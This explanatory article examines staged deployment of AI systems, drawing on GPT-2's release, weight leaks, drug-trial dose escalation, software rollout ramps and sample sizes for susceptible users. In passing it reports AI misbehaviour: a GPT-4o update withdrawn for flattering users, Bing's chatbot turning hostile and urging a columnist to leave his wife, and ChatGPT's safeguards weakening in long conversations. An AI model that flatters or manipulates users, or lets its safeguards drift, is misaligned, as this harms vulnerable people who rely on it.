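# Staged deployment of AI systems and how well early stages predict later risk

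## What is staged deployment, and what is each stage for?

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in steps. The developer first gives the system to a small, chosen group under tight limits, and widens access only if the results are acceptable. Software companies have long released new versions this way, and drug trials similarly move from small groups to large ones. For AI systems, the practice became a subject of public debate in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, initially withholding the larger ones.

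A *stage* is a period in which a defined group uses the system under defined limits, before a decision to widen, hold or withdraw access. The *gate* is that decision, including the evidence required to pass it. *Exposure* is how much contact people or other systems have with the AI. It depends on the number of users, the amount and length of use, the tools and permissions granted, and the safeguards in force. Exposure can therefore rise without more users, as when a thousand testers who could only chat with a model can now have it run code and send email. *Rollback* means withdrawing a version from its users, usually by restoring the earlier one. It stops further harm from that version but does not undo harm already done.

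For a language model the usual order is roughly this:

| Stage | Who has the system | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Everything, including whether outsiders know that the system exists |
| Expert testing | Outside specialists who try to find faults | Who tests, for how long, with which safeguards on |
| Vetted-partner release | Organisations that the developer or a government has approved | Which organisations, and for which uses |
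| A/B test | A small random share of users, while the rest keep the old version | The size of the share, and a quick return to the old version |
| Opt-in preview | Any user who chooses to try it | Usage caps, tools, safeguards |
| General release | All customers, or the public | Safeguards, monitoring, rollback |
| Release of weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Almost nothing |

Developers skip steps, merge them or change their order, and many models never reach the last row. A model's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer.

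Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, lists six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release differs from the other five because it is a path through them and could end at any of them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) avoids this mismatch by treating time separately, with access widening through staged release and shrinking again when a developer retires a model. Solaiman also defines staging as release over a predetermined amount of time, with the intervals meant for work such as monitoring malicious users and studying harms. A predetermined date does not act as a gate, though, if the next stage opens on that date whatever the results. Solaiman finds no standard interval, and says substantial research on social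 effects needs several weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Three purposes

People give three reasons for staged deployment, often together. The first is to limit harm while little is known, so that a dangerous system will have hurt few people by the time anyone notices. The second is to learn about risk. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) follow the EU's AI Act in defining risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The third is to give others time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) combines the last two reasons in its account of GPT-2, whose release was delayed to allow time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

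Keeping exposure low limits the harm a model can do, but it also gives the developer less chance to discover harms. Fifty careful employees who chat with a model for a week will do little damage, but they will also learn little about a fault that appears once in a million conversations. The developer can learn more from an A/B test, which compares versions by assigning users at random, but testing on one per cent of a service with 100 million users exposes a million people, who may not know they are in a test. People outside the company also get no time to prepare for the unannounced change.

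The third purpose requires at least selective disclosure. A long, secret internal stage may limit harm very well while leaving everyone else as unprepared as before. A vetted-partner release can help some organisations prepare. Those with early access to a model that is good at finding security holes can repair their own software first, which was the idea behind Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. However, security professionals' use of a model is weak evidence of how the public will use it.

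Even with disclosure, staged release only gives people time to prepare, and they still have to use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places staged release and adaptation at different points on a causal chain that runs from the development of a capability, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and its wider impact. Staged release acts on diffusion, while adaptation acts later, for instance when a company trains its staff to recognise fraudulent emails that an AI system wrote. The time to prepare may also be short, because other developers catch up. The paper cites an estimate that training GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

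### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text, and could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose by doing this repeatedly. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on it and released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), presents the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

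This was staging by *capability*, in which the public got a more powerful model at each step. Staging by *access* keeps the model fixed and lets more people use it, so the developer has to judge whether the new users resemble the old ones. If the model changes too, the developer must also judge whether the new model behaves like the old one, which is a lot to assume. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy testing, takes the strict view that even a retrained model is a new release and needs its own assessment.

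OpenAI did both. While the public had the smaller versions, four research groups studied the unreleased full model under agreements with the company. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from versions of the model that had been *fine-tuned*, or trained further on specialised text. In its August 2019 update, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might still stop the full release. It set no numerical threshold for either, so outsiders could not tell how serious the findings or misuse would have to be.

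The partners' results were mixed. In one group of Cornell's readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had selected some of the model's better samples. By November, Cornell had average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full model. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the 774-million one, which had scored 0.65 above the 355-million one, and OpenAI gave this small increase as a reason for releasing the full model. This was a fair use of a stage, because Cornell had tested the full model itself instead of extrapolating from a smaller one. But a credibility score is a *surrogate measure*, a quick result that stands in for the harm of interest, which here is successful disinformation.

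Middlebury's researchers showed that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda by doing so themselves for four ideologies. OpenAI released the model anyway. In August, the company had estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to work, while existing methods were only accurate in the low to mid 90s. The detector it published with the full model caught about 95% of that model's output, which OpenAI called too low for use without other checks. OpenAI had never made good detection a condition of release, and it is hard to say what result would have led it to hold the model back.

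OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its evidence was limited. It conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, and people were running the smaller models on their own machines, where it had no access to logs. The company also expected misuse to become more likely as outputs grew more reliable and coherent, and a bigger model would be expected to write more coherently. The lack of observed misuse of the 774-million-parameter version was therefore poor grounds for expecting little misuse of the full one. Early results on detection were also a poor guide, and here OpenAI could measure the problem. Larger models' text was harder to classify, so a detector's score on a small model would have overstated how well it would work on a large one.

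The release did somewhat better at giving others time. OpenAI published samples from the larger models and a first detector in May, months before the full weights. It also talked with other developers, more than five of which had replicated GPT-2 by August. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, adopted similar staged releases for their own systems. CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, recounts that an independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with the company and others. By November, though, other groups had released larger language models, so the last stage could limit very little harm, and its remaining value was in what people might learn from it. OpenAI said it kept to its plan in order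 to give the community a test case of a complete staged release.

### What the critics said

According to CSET, policy researchers mostly welcomed OpenAI's attempt at a staged release of GPT-2, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for publicity that made OpenAI's work harder to check. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the same split days after the announcement. Academics who work on language processing objected that the model was nothing special and that secrecy served mainly to generate hype. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that the policy hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and would do little to stop malicious people from building their own version. EFF, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had given the full model to a few journalists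 instead of the public, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed.

Hugh Zhang (2019) made the most developed objection in The Gradient, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang separates destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Awareness doesn't protect people from a bomb, so destructive technologies have to be restricted. A forgery, however, loses most of its power once people know that forgeries are easy to make, which Zhang says is why Photoshop has done so little harm. Zhang therefore argued for publicizing GPT-2, and added that none of the samples OpenAI had shown was good enough for direct misuse. In the terms used above, Zhang gives up on limiting harm from deceptive technologies and relies wholly on preparation. But people who distrust all text may also stop believing true reports, and awareness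 does little against spam, which works by volume. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, disputed the premise that wider access to AI is good in itself. The two articles disagreed less in practice than their titles suggest, because Zhang accepted a short delay for especially risky deceptive technologies, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date.

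Another criticism is that developers choose who gets early access, and a partner that depends on the developer for access has a reason to withhold unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead, partly to remove the fear of losing access and partly to bring in a wider range of uses than the developer would think of.

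### Why released weights end staging

OpenAI released every public version of GPT-2 as downloadable weights, so it could withhold the next version but could not withdraw one it had already released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of models with public weights, including two that bear directly on staging, which are that the developer cannot rescind access and cannot monitor use. The developer therefore cannot roll back a release, and it learns about harm only if somebody reports it. It also loses control of exposure, since users can alter the model and remove its safeguards. A company that hosts a closed model, by contrast, can repair it for everyone at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing an open model from hosting sites is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but determined ones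 can find copies elsewhere.

Restricting the weights to approved people offers limited protection, as Stability AI found in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a "first stage" in which researchers could apply for the weights, while more than 10,000 testers were already producing 1.7 million images a day. Just over a thousand researchers received the code, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Before the public release, the weights reportedly appeared on the message board 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records this from one press report and dates it to 17 August. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after hosted access began, which fits that date only if access began around 5 August.

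The public release came on 22 August, with a licence that set terms of use and a classifier that removed some unwanted images. Stability AI presented these as products of the test phase, and copies that leaked earlier would have circulated without them. The leak probably made a modest difference to the total harm, because the company published the weights within days and users could readily adjust the classifier. But it shows that an approval list does little to control access once recipients have a file they can copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recounts that Meta restricted its LLaMA language model to researchers it approved case by case, and that the weights were on the open internet a week later. A developer therefore needs enough evidence to justify a release before it shares the first copy of the weights, even with a partner it knows.

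### The assumption behind every gate

When a developer can still withhold or withdraw access, a gate is useful only if early results predict later ones. That prediction can fail in three ways. The early users may differ from the later ones, since expert testers and paying enthusiasts are not representative of the people who arrive after general release. The mechanisms of harm may also differ, as when machine-written text overwhelms a website that a few hundred users could not have overwhelmed. Finally, the developer may have measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, although early users had seemed to like it. GPT-2's release was open to all three failures because its partners were academics, the harm they feared was mass propaganda, and the decision at the last gate rested partly on a credibility score.

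## How can exposure to an AI system be raised in steps?

A developer widening access to an AI system must choose how far to go and in what respects, since exposure can grow in several at once. Many proposals for doing this in steps borrow from drug trials, but much of the practice comes from software companies.

### Drug trials

Companies test a new drug on people in numbered phases. In phase I they generally give rising doses to a few healthy volunteers, with safety as the main outcome, as *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes. Cancer drugs are an exception, usually given first to patients for whom other treatments have failed. In phase II companies give the drug to a small number of patients with the disease, to learn whether it works and at what dose. Phase III tests whether it works at the intended dose in many more patients. In phase IV, after approval,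 companies and regulators watch for harms too rare or too slow to appear in the earlier trials.

Within phase I, the best-known way to raise the dose is the 3+3 rule, which Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace to a course held in Brussels in 1972. Doctors count *dose-limiting toxicities*, meaning side effects serious enough to disrupt a patient's usual activities and need treatment. The rule runs as follows:

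1. Treat three patients at the starting dose, one at a time, at least a week apart.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity in the first cycle of treatment, give the next three patients the next dose up.
3. If two or three of them have one, stop the trial.
4. If exactly one has one, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up if none of the new three has one, and otherwise stop.

The dose typically doubles at the first increase, then rises by 67%, 50% and 40%, and by 33% each time after that. The last dose, or the one below it, becomes the *maximum tolerated dose*.

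The rule is easy to follow, but three or six patients reveal very little. Jaki and colleagues calculate that one toxicity in three patients fits a true rate anywhere between 0.8% and 90.6%, and that two in six fit anything from 4.3% to 77.7%. The chance of a wrong step is also easy to work out. If a dose seriously harms each patient with probability *p*, the rule moves up from it with probability

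(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a serious reaction, and the second is the chance that one does and none of the next three do. If the risk of a serious reaction is 25%, the rule raises the dose 60% of the time, and if the risk is 40%, it still does so 31% of the time. Testing the next dose would probably reveal the mistake, but it would harm more patients in the process.

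Statisticians have better methods than the 3+3 rule, which uses only the results at the current dose. In the *continual reassessment method*, they start with an assumed curve that relates dose to risk, update it with the results from every patient so far, and give the next patients the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target. Jaki and colleagues cite a finding that trials with adaptive designs of this sort treated 55% of patients at the best dose, against 35% under 3+3. The 3+3 rule is still the usual choice in phase I cancer trials. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* found that its share had fallen from 88% in an earlier review to 74% in 2020–22.

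The wait between patients matters as much as the size of the dose, as a 2006 London trial of TGN1412 showed. The drug was an antibody that activates immune cells, intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Six healthy men received a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. They began to react within minutes, and all six went into intensive care with multiple organ failure. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, notes that the investigators left too little time between volunteers and that the sixth man received his infusion after the first had begun to react. The starting dose was too high, but if the investigators had waited a day after the first man's infusion, the trial would probably have injured only him.

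*Sentinel dosing* builds in that wait by giving one person in the first group a single dose before everyone else, while the investigators watch what happens. They can also dose the rest one person or small group at a time, with a set interval between them. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the British regulator accepts trials without a sentinel if the company justifies leaving it out, while the German regulator regularly objects when it is missing.

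A sentinel only catches fast reactions. In 2016 a volunteer died in a French trial of another drug, BIA 10-2474, and *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* points out that the death came in the part of the trial where volunteers took repeated doses, which can build up in the body. The European Medicines Agency revised its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* in 2017 in response to that death. Fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, took even longer to show its harm. Attarwala recounts that a pilot study treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and found no sign of liver damage at first. In the longer trial that followed, the first patient fell seriously ill in week 13. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but some patients had already taken a harmful amount. Five died, and two survived only with liver transplants.

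### How often a good early result survives

Drug development also offers a rough base rate for how far to trust an early stage. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023:

| Step | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% |
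| All four | 6.7% |

A drug that did well enough to enter phase II had little more than a one-in-four chance of passing it. More recently, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reported that success rates across the industry had not changed from the previous year.

These numbers are a loose guide for AI. Phase I mostly tests safety and phase II mostly tests whether the drug works, so a failure in phase II usually doesn't mean that the phase I safety result was wrong. Companies also drop drugs for reasons unrelated to either, and a press release from Epistemic AI (2026) says business decisions are now the most common reason for ending phase II and III trials early. Pass rates also depend on what each phase tests. Chancellor reports that success in phase I fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, as companies increasingly checked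 for early signs of benefit there and gave up sooner on weak drugs. For AI too, a pass in one stage is poor evidence about a later stage that tests something else.

### Software ramps

Software companies raise exposure mainly by increasing the share of users who get the new version. They might start with 1% and move up to everyone over days or weeks. Many also roll the new version back automatically as soon as errors or complaints pass a threshold.

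LinkedIn, which was running more than 5,000 experiments a year, published one of the more detailed schemes. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, found that LinkedIn staff had used over 300 different sequences of steps in a single year, and typically spent about six days on each step whatever its purpose. They proposed four phases instead. The first is a series of small steps (1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of users) and is only for catching serious harm. The second is a week or more at 50%, which gives the most precise comparison between the new and old versions. The third is an optional day or so at about 75%, to check that the servers can handle the load. In the fourth, also optional, around 5% of users keep the old version for a month or more, to see whether the effects last.

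In the first phase, an algorithm decides when to move up. The risk of going to a share *q* of users is

*R*(*q*) = |*δ*| × *r* × *q*,

where *δ* is the relative change in some measure among the users whom the new feature affects, and *r* is the share of users it affects. LinkedIn may widen access only if *R*(*q*) is below a tolerance that it has set for that measure. Suppose a new version lowers a satisfaction score by 4% among affected users, that it affects half of all users, and that the tolerance is 0.2%. At 10% of users the risk is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1, or exactly 0.2%, so the company can go that far. At 25% it is 0.5%, which is too much. LinkedIn also puts a floor under *r* and *q*, so that severe harm to a small group still counts. It treats large improvements as risks too, because a rise in a measure can turn out to be bad. For a chatbot, longer conversations might be a case of that.

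Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from 484 past experiments. It would have stopped 29% of them before they reached half of users, including 9% at the 1% step and 13% at the 25% step. For 58% of the experiments, it would have recommended going beyond 5% of users after one day, and a full week's data never changed that recommendation. This is good evidence that the algorithm is consistent, but weaker evidence that it is right, because the test compared its early recommendations with its own later ones, using the same measures.

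Two of LinkedIn's choices would be dangerous to copy for AI. The company accepts up to a 20% chance of raising exposure when the true risk is above its tolerance, because it can spot bad experiments quickly. If the data are still unclear after seven days, its algorithm recommends raising exposure anyway. Both choices are reasonable for a new page layout that the company can withdraw in minutes. But when a harm takes weeks to develop, the data would probably still be unclear after seven days whether or not the system was safe.

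Still, the paper points out that a small stage can do more harm than a large one if it lasts long enough. A change that cuts revenue by 1% would go unnoticed in a two-week stage with 10% of users, but would show up in a two-day stage with 50%. The first stage is equivalent to exposing all users for 1.4 days, and the second to exposing them for one day. A small, slow stage is safer only if it can detect the harm, or if the harm is so severe that limiting the number of victims matters more than finding out quickly.

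Medicine has an intermediate stage for AI, in which clinicians use a system on real patients at a small scale before any large trial. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting such studies of systems that help clinicians make decisions. It was developed through a consensus process with 151 experts, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists its four concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. To study human factors, researchers look at how clinicians use the system, for example when they override it. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, includes the intended users, the intended patients and the system's place in their care. DECIDE-AI usefully adds to the software model, which records what users do but seldom why. But it only covers how studies are reported, so researchers still have to decide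 the size of each step and the rule for stopping.

### What is a dose of an AI system?

A drug's dose is an amount per kilogram, repeated so many times a day. For a chatbot, a developer has to treat the number of users and the use per person as separate axes, because the total number of messages, perhaps the nearest equivalent to a dose, combines the two. A million messages could come from 100,000 people who send ten each, or from 1,000 people who send a thousand each. Both would give the developer the same chance of seeing a fault that affects messages at random. A harm that builds up in a person could show up only among the heavy users, but that group is probably too small to include people with unusual problems. Use per person divides further into messages per day, the length of each conversation, and the months over which someone keeps coming back.

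A developer can limit the length of conversations and then raise the limit in steps, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot in 2023. Microsoft opened the chatbot to people from a waiting list that February, and in some very long conversations it became hostile or declared its love for the user. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, published a two-hour exchange in which it urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February, the company limited users to 5 turns (a question and its reply) per conversation and 50 per day. It raised the limits to 6 and 60 within days, and to 30 and 300 by June.

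This is the clearest case of a developer reducing how much each person could use a system, then raising the limit in steps while the number of users kept growing. It was a poor experiment because Microsoft changed the system as it relaxed the caps, and no comparison group kept the longer conversations. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much of the improvement came from the caps. Microsoft also said only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages, so a test with typical users would have contained few conversations of the kind that went wrong.

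Better models still have this problem. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In its example, the model points a user to a suicide hotline when he first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages gives an answer that goes against its training. A developer that tests only opening messages will therefore overestimate how safe the system is in long conversations. It could find this particular fault with fairly little effort by running long scripted conversations before any member of the public has one.

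Months of use are harder to speed up. In the largest early trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and collected over 300,000 messages (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the person liked). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

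The assigned conditions had modest and mixed effects. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. The voice modes seemed better than text at first, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. The most widely reported result was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But the researchers had not randomised the amount of use beyond the five-minute minimum, and lonely people may choose to talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one at all made people better or worse off. To learn the effect of the amount of use, the researchers would have had to assign daily limits at random, such as ten minutes for some people and an hour for others.

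In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomised a different kind of dose, which was how inclined a model was to seek a relationship with the user. They varied this by altering the model's internal activity, and ran trials with 3,532 people in all. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions became less enjoyable while people's attachment to them grew, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A one-week stage that relied on enjoyment would have missed this. The effects also didn't rise steadily with the dose, because moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment. This makes it harder to borrow phase I designs, since 3+3 and its usual replacements assume that a higher dose is at least as risky as a lower one. If a middle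 setting can be the worst, a clean result at the top of the range is weak evidence that the settings below it are safe.

Other axes have less direct evidence behind them. *Memory* lets a chatbot carry information from one conversation to the next. This can turn many short conversations into something like one long one, which makes a limit on turns somewhat less effective. *Tools and permissions* determine what the system can do besides talk. An assistant that reads email can leak a secret, and one that sends email can also defraud a stranger. The natural steps are to let it read email, then draft it, then send it with a person's approval, and finally send it alone. The last step also raises *autonomy*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe as the extent to which an agent operates without user involvement.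 They recommend starting tests in simulation and gradually increasing exposure to possible harm. Autonomy deserves its own axis because an agent with unchanged permissions can make many more mistakes if a person checks it once a day instead of after every action.

A developer can also raise exposure by removing *safeguards*. If a company tests a model with a filter that blocks dangerous requests and later sells it to trusted customers without the filter, those customers are using a system that wasn't tested in the earlier stage.

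### An example schedule for a companion chatbot

Suppose a company wants to replace the model behind its companion chatbot. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real company would need sample-size calculations to choose its own.

| Step | Who has it, and for how long | What changes | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 adult testers for two weeks, one of whom starts two days early | First use: 30 messages a day, 20 turns per conversation, no memory | Any reply encourages self-harm |
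| 2 | 200 adult volunteers for four weeks | More users | A clinician judges that the chatbot contributed to a serious event |
| 3 | The same volunteers for four more weeks | Up to 100 turns per conversation and 150 messages a day | The misbehaviour rate after turn 50 is more than double the rate in the first 20 turns |
| 4 | 2,000 new volunteers for three months | Memory for a random half; a cap of 50 or 150 messages a day, also at random | Either the memory group or the high-cap group is lonelier or more dependent by a margin fixed in advance |
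| 5 | 1%, then 5%, then 25% of adult subscribers, four weeks each | More users, chosen at random | Serious complaints exceed those about the old model by a fixed margin |
| 6 | All adult subscribers except a random 5%, for six months | More users | People with the new model do worse than the 5% on the measures from step 4 |

The stopping rules from earlier steps stay in force. The early tester in step 1 is a sentinel, but she can catch only gross faults that appear within two days. Step 3 raises conversation length while the company can still read a good share of the conversations. The daily cap has to rise too, since nobody can have a 100-turn conversation on 30 messages a day, so even a careful schedule can't always change one variable at a time. Step 4 assigns the amount of use at random, which the MIT and OpenAI trial did not do. Because a cap limits use without determining it, the company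 should compare everyone in the two groups as assigned, including those who never come near their limit.

The rule in step 2 depends on a clinician's judgement because, among 200 people over a month, somebody may well have a crisis that has nothing to do with the chatbot. Without a comparison group, the company can't tell from the number of crises whether the chatbot caused any of them. From step 5, it can compare users of the new model with the other subscribers, most of whom still have the old one. The company also needs to follow up with people who quit, or it will measure only those whom the chatbot suits.

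The company also needs a plan for stopping, because users who have grown attached to a companion may be distressed when it changes or disappears. An abrupt rollback could therefore hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. If the danger is immediate, the company should withdraw the model anyway and offer support. If the problem is slowly growing dependence, it could instead lower the daily cap over several weeks.

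### Where the drug analogy fails

The largest difference from a phase I trial is that exposure to an AI system has no single dose axis, so it isn't always clear which of two steps is higher. With eight axes and only three levels on each, a developer would face 3⁸, or 6,561, possible combinations, and could test very few of them. The schedule above is one path through these combinations, and a developer who followed it would learn little about those off the path, such as a companion with memory that can also spend the user's money.

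An AI product also changes during its trial. A drug company normally carries the same molecule from phase I to phase III, whereas a chatbot's developer may alter the model, its instructions or its filters every few weeks, as Microsoft did with Bing. The developer could freeze the system during each stage, but would then have to leave known faults in place, and a six-month result might arrive after the model has been replaced. A workable compromise is to repeat quick tests, such as long scripted conversations, after every change, and to repeat the months-long steps when the developer changes the model, its memory or its permissions. This relies on the developer to recognise which changes are large, and it may miss small changes that also matter.

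Finally, most drugs act mainly on the person who takes them, and in a trial that person has agreed to take part. An AI system also affects people who never use it, and a stage that collects data only from users will miss them. In the companion schedule, none of the six steps would measure the effect on a husband whose wife gives him less attention because she uses the companion.

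## Who should be exposed first?

An early stage is more likely to reveal a rare harm if its members are unusually likely to notice that harm or to suffer it. Such people form a *high-sensitivity group*. A chemist, for example, can show what a model is able to do by judging whether its instructions for making a poison would work. A man with a history of psychosis who confides in a chatbot that agrees with him is more easily harmed than most users, and his experience can show how the system affects a person.

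Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had it tested by people who were good at noticing faults, including more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare, who probed it over six months (Wang, Cooper and Eby, 2024, *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*). Such experts can find in an afternoon a fault that ordinary users might meet once in many thousands of conversations. But because experts look for faults, their results are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet them. The developer also has to act on what testers notice. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Developers give cyber defenders early access for a different reason, mainly so that the defenders can repair their own systems.

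Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that a bad reply won't endanger an expert who is pretending to be suicidal to test a model. They add that no study has shown that assessments with standardised patients, the actors who help train clinicians, can detect or predict harm from treatment. They think harm in therapy usually builds up over many turns and may become visible only after a session ends.

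Susceptible users can reveal this kind of harm, but they may not report it. Someone in a manic episode might give the highest rating to a chatbot that praises his plans. Susceptibility also depends on the harm, so testing with people who have had psychosis would do little to show whether a voice assistant makes pensioners easier to defraud. The rate of harm in a susceptible group also differs from the rate among all users, so the developer would have to reweight the results to estimate the overall rate.

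### How many people a susceptible group saves

If a harm strikes each user independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* users is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects a fraction *p* of users, a developer needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) users, or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. For a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, that is about 30,000 users. In a group where the harm is 20 times as common, or 1 in 500, about 1,500 are enough. A company could interview 1,500 people every week, but interviewing 30,000 would be very hard.

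The reduction in group size depends on how accurately the developer identifies high-risk people. If half of the recruits have only average risk, the harm is 10.5 times as common in the group as among all users, and the developer needs about 2,900 people. If high-risk people make up 1% of all users and have 20 times the average risk, only a fifth of all cases will occur among them. The rest will occur among people who were not recruited for this stage, and may have different causes.

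The developer must also tell these cases apart from crises with other causes, which is why step 2 of the companion schedule relied on a clinician's judgement. At a rate of 1 in 500, the developer should expect three cases among 1,500 people. If 1% of those 1,500 people would have had a crisis during the stage anyway, there would be 15 other crises on average. That number would often vary by four in either direction by chance, so three more would not stand out.

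A randomised comparison could separate the two, but it would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 43,000 people in each of two groups. If both rates were 20 times lower among ordinary users, the developer would need about 860,000 in each. Recruiting susceptible people would still cut the number by a factor of 20, but the stage would no longer be small. With 1,500 people, the developer would still have to rely on a clinician to separate the two.

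### Susceptible users of ChatGPT

The best-known figures on susceptible users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The third column below converts its percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in September 2025. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI for that user count.

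| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added together. In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

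To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis that might change substantially. The main difficulty is false alarms, which OpenAI compares to screening for a rare disease. If a condition affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 1,000, the test will produce about ten false alarms for every true case. The system will also miss people who are ill but don't mention any sign of it, so the true numbers could be higher or lower than the estimates.

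These are counts of people who show signs of distress, not of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. ChatGPT may have helped some of them. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these because its methods will change. A later rise or fall in the percentages would therefore be weak evidence that users were doing worse or better.

Even if the figures are only rough estimates, a small random group is a poor way to detect harm to people with psychosis. A preview with 1,000 randomly chosen users has about an even chance of including nobody who shows signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The developer would have to enrol more than two million random users to include 1,500 such people. A 1% A/B test on a service of ChatGPT's size would reach eight million users. About 5,600 of them would show those signs in a given week, and the developer would probably have arranged no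 help for them.

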